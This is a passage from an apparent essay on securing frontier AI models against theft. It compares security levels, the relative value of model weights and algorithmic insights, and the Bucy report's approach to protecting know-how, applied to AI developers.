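| 1 | Amateur ($1,000) | Software that detects intruders |
| 2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets ($10,000) | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Criminal group ($1 million) or an insider | Formal secrecy labels, no personal devices |
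| 4 | Standard operation by a leading state ($10 million) | Limits on travel and remote work, searches on leaving |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by a leading state ($1 billion) | Isolated buildings, security-cleared staff, living quarters on site |

The first two levels are mostly good practice that costs little. The researchers expect the rules at the top levels to change how a company works. The main protection is to divide the knowledge so that no employee has all of it, but AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects. The experts disagreed about whether this was worth it. Some with a background in computer security doubted that measures such as soundproof rooms were necessary, while most of those from intelligence considered them essential.

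The 2026 report does not replace the earlier one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies to secure their weights first, partly because weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them, and then to protect their insights as well. They also think it could be reasonable to guard the weights at level 4 and the insights at level 2.

### Know-how that fits in a conversation

Bucy's Defense Science Board task force and RAND's researchers agree that know-how can be worth more than a product, but they differ on how easily it leaks. The task force thought people were unlikely to pass on manufacturing know-how by accident, because it consisted of a large amount of detail learned slowly. It also thought major breakthroughs were easier to protect than small improvements, since only a few people understand a breakthrough at first.

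Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Their example is the attention mechanism in the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. It was among the most important ideas in AI, but someone could have revealed it in a phone call or at a party.

Both descriptions fit parts of AI. A new way of rewarding a model may take one line to write down, whereas a complete training system can involve tens of thousands of lines of code and the experience of the people who keep it running. The formula alone may also be of limited use. DeepSeek's published reward formula worked poorly for the DAPO researchers until they made several further changes, and a thief who had overheard it would have had much the same difficulty.

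### What a thief could learn from the weights

Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that stolen weights would not help a rival's research much. They would reveal the architecture "but not much else". He adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the company's methods too. The post is short, and he describes it as hastily written.

This seems roughly right for a large model whose training data is secret, though "not much else" is a little too strong. Researchers have got OLMo 2 to write out close matches to many of its fine-tuning examples, and a thief could try the same on stolen weights. But nobody has recovered a full training recipe that way.

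Banerjee makes an exception for models that have learned the company's own secrets. If a developer trained a model on internal documents about its methods, a thief could ask the model about them. The same could happen with a model that keeps learning while the company's researchers use it. One reader replied that today's leading models don't reveal how they were trained, and doubted that their training data included this information. The reader may well be right about models sold to the public, but a model that a company built to help its own researchers would be more likely to have been trained on such documents, and also more useful to a thief. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues evidently take the risk seriously, because they include limits on using algorithmic insights as training data at level 2, among the cheaper measures.

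If the exception applies to a model, the distinction between product and process knowledge becomes much less useful for that model. A thief can't ask a jet engine how its maker heat-treated the turbine blades, but might be able to ask a model how it was trained, if its training data included the right documents. The thief would still have to check that the model's answers weren't made up.

### Judging weights by their usefulness

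Bucy's task force relaxed its attitude to products only where the product itself was of little military use. It wanted officials to start by asking whether a product was significant "in itself, based on performance capabilities". Model weights are a finished product and usually reveal little about how to make a better one, but the Bucy report seems to favour guarding methods over weights only if the weights themselves are of little military use.

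Some AI models could meet that test easily. If a model can find serious flaws in other people's software, someone who steals it can start looking for flaws the same day, without knowing what data it was trained on. Buyers' promises, which the task force thought officials relied on too much, would help little against a thief, who hasn't made any. The model's own safeguards wouldn't help much either, since Banerjee expects thieves to remove them by fine-tuning.

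The task force's second question was whether a product provides a critical manufacturing capability, as keystone equipment does. A model that speeds up AI research might provide one. Banerjee sees "decent value" in stealing such a model before its developer releases it. He imagines one that makes research five times as fast, which could help a lagging country overtake the leader. Even a less capable model can help produce others, because its owner can use its answers for distillation. A thief with such weights could make progress without learning the original recipe.

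The case for guarding weights is weaker when similar models are already public. Banerjee doubts that a stolen model would sell for much if open-weight models were only a couple of months behind it. Methods may stay valuable for longer, but mainly to someone who can afford to train large models. A criminal group with a few dozen chips would probably prefer the weights, while a large company with thousands of chips but weaker training methods might prefer the methods.

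Developers can also decide that a particular model is safe to give away. RAND sees no value in securing copies of weights that are already public, and says the decision to publish should depend on the model's risks. OpenAI's release of gpt-oss without its training data resembles the recommendation of Bucy's task force that companies be free to sell ordinary commercial products as long as they didn't teach buyers how to make them.
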